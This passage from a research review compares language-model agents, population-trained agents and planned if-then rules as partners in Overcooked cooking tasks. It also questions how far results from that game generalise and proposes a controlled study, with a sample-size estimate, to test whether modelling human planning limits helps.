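A general-purpose language model may need neither a population of training partners nor an explicit theory, because it has learned how people behave from a great deal of text. The experiments on policy trees included two agents, ProAgent and CausalPlan, that use a language model to choose actions as they play. With AI partners, ProAgent averaged 142 and CausalPlan 144 across five kitchens and both starting positions. The best population-trained agent, COLE, averaged 119, and fictitious co-play averaged 109.

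The if-then rules averaged 154, only about 6% more than CausalPlan. Zhang and colleagues report a 35% improvement for the rules, but that is over the average of all the competing methods, including weak ones such as self-play.

Zhang and colleagues left ProAgent out of the human test because the game doesn't pause and people would have had to wait too long for its moves. Their rules avoid this delay because the language model runs before the game starts, which cut the time per decision by 97% compared with the two agents that query a language model during play. But ProAgent adjusted best to unfamiliar kitchens, since it could reason about each one afresh.

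These scores do not show that language models understand what people find difficult, because the partners were programs and the rules GPT-4o wrote contain nothing about how far ahead a partner can plan. A newer model still failed most of the time in the harder *NestRL* kitchen, where each partner could make only some of the recipes.

### The tasks behind the results

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one game, *Overcooked*. In the CECP study, Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use it to study work with unfamiliar partners, and almost all of them focus on varying the partner. Players can see everything in the game, always know the goal, and usually can't talk to each other. Most office and hospital jobs differ in all three respects, and colleagues may work together for years instead of a few minutes.

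*Overcooked* may also favour population training over models of limited planning, because most people can probably plan a soup easily. Teams lose points mainly through collisions, duplicated jobs and clashing conventions, which training with a varied population teaches an agent to handle. A model of planning depth can help only when a task requires more planning than people can do. The chess and gem puzzles described earlier are designed to require this, but researchers have not used them to compare the two approaches.

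### A fair comparison

None of the 2026 tests described here compared a population-trained agent with one that models human limits. A fair test would give both the same network, the same amount of training, the same practice tasks and the same access to recordings of people. The agents would differ only in their training partners:

- The first agent would train with half-trained copies of self-play agents.
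- The second would train with the same number of planners that search to different depths.
- The third would train with half of each.

The gem maps would suit such a test if two players shared the route. As in the test of acceptance proposed earlier, participants would first solve some maps alone. They would then play with all three agents in random order without knowing which was which. Each agent would also play with a partner who does nothing, so researchers could subtract what it earns alone. Participants would rate each agent and choose one for a final paid round.

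If modelling human limits helps, the agent that does so should do better mainly on maps that require planning further ahead than the participant can, and its advantage should be larger with people who plan less far ahead. If variety among training partners is enough, the agent trained on many partners should do as well on every map. Researchers could also repeat the training with larger populations of partners. If the advantage disappeared as the population grew, that would mean the agent trained on many partners had only needed more of them.

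If each participant plays with both agents, a study needs about 34 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference between the agents of half a standard deviation, where the standard deviation is that of the per-person differences. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 90 people. Testing whether the advantage depends on a person's planning depth would take still more. The tests of partner-aware skills and policy trees had about 20 people each.
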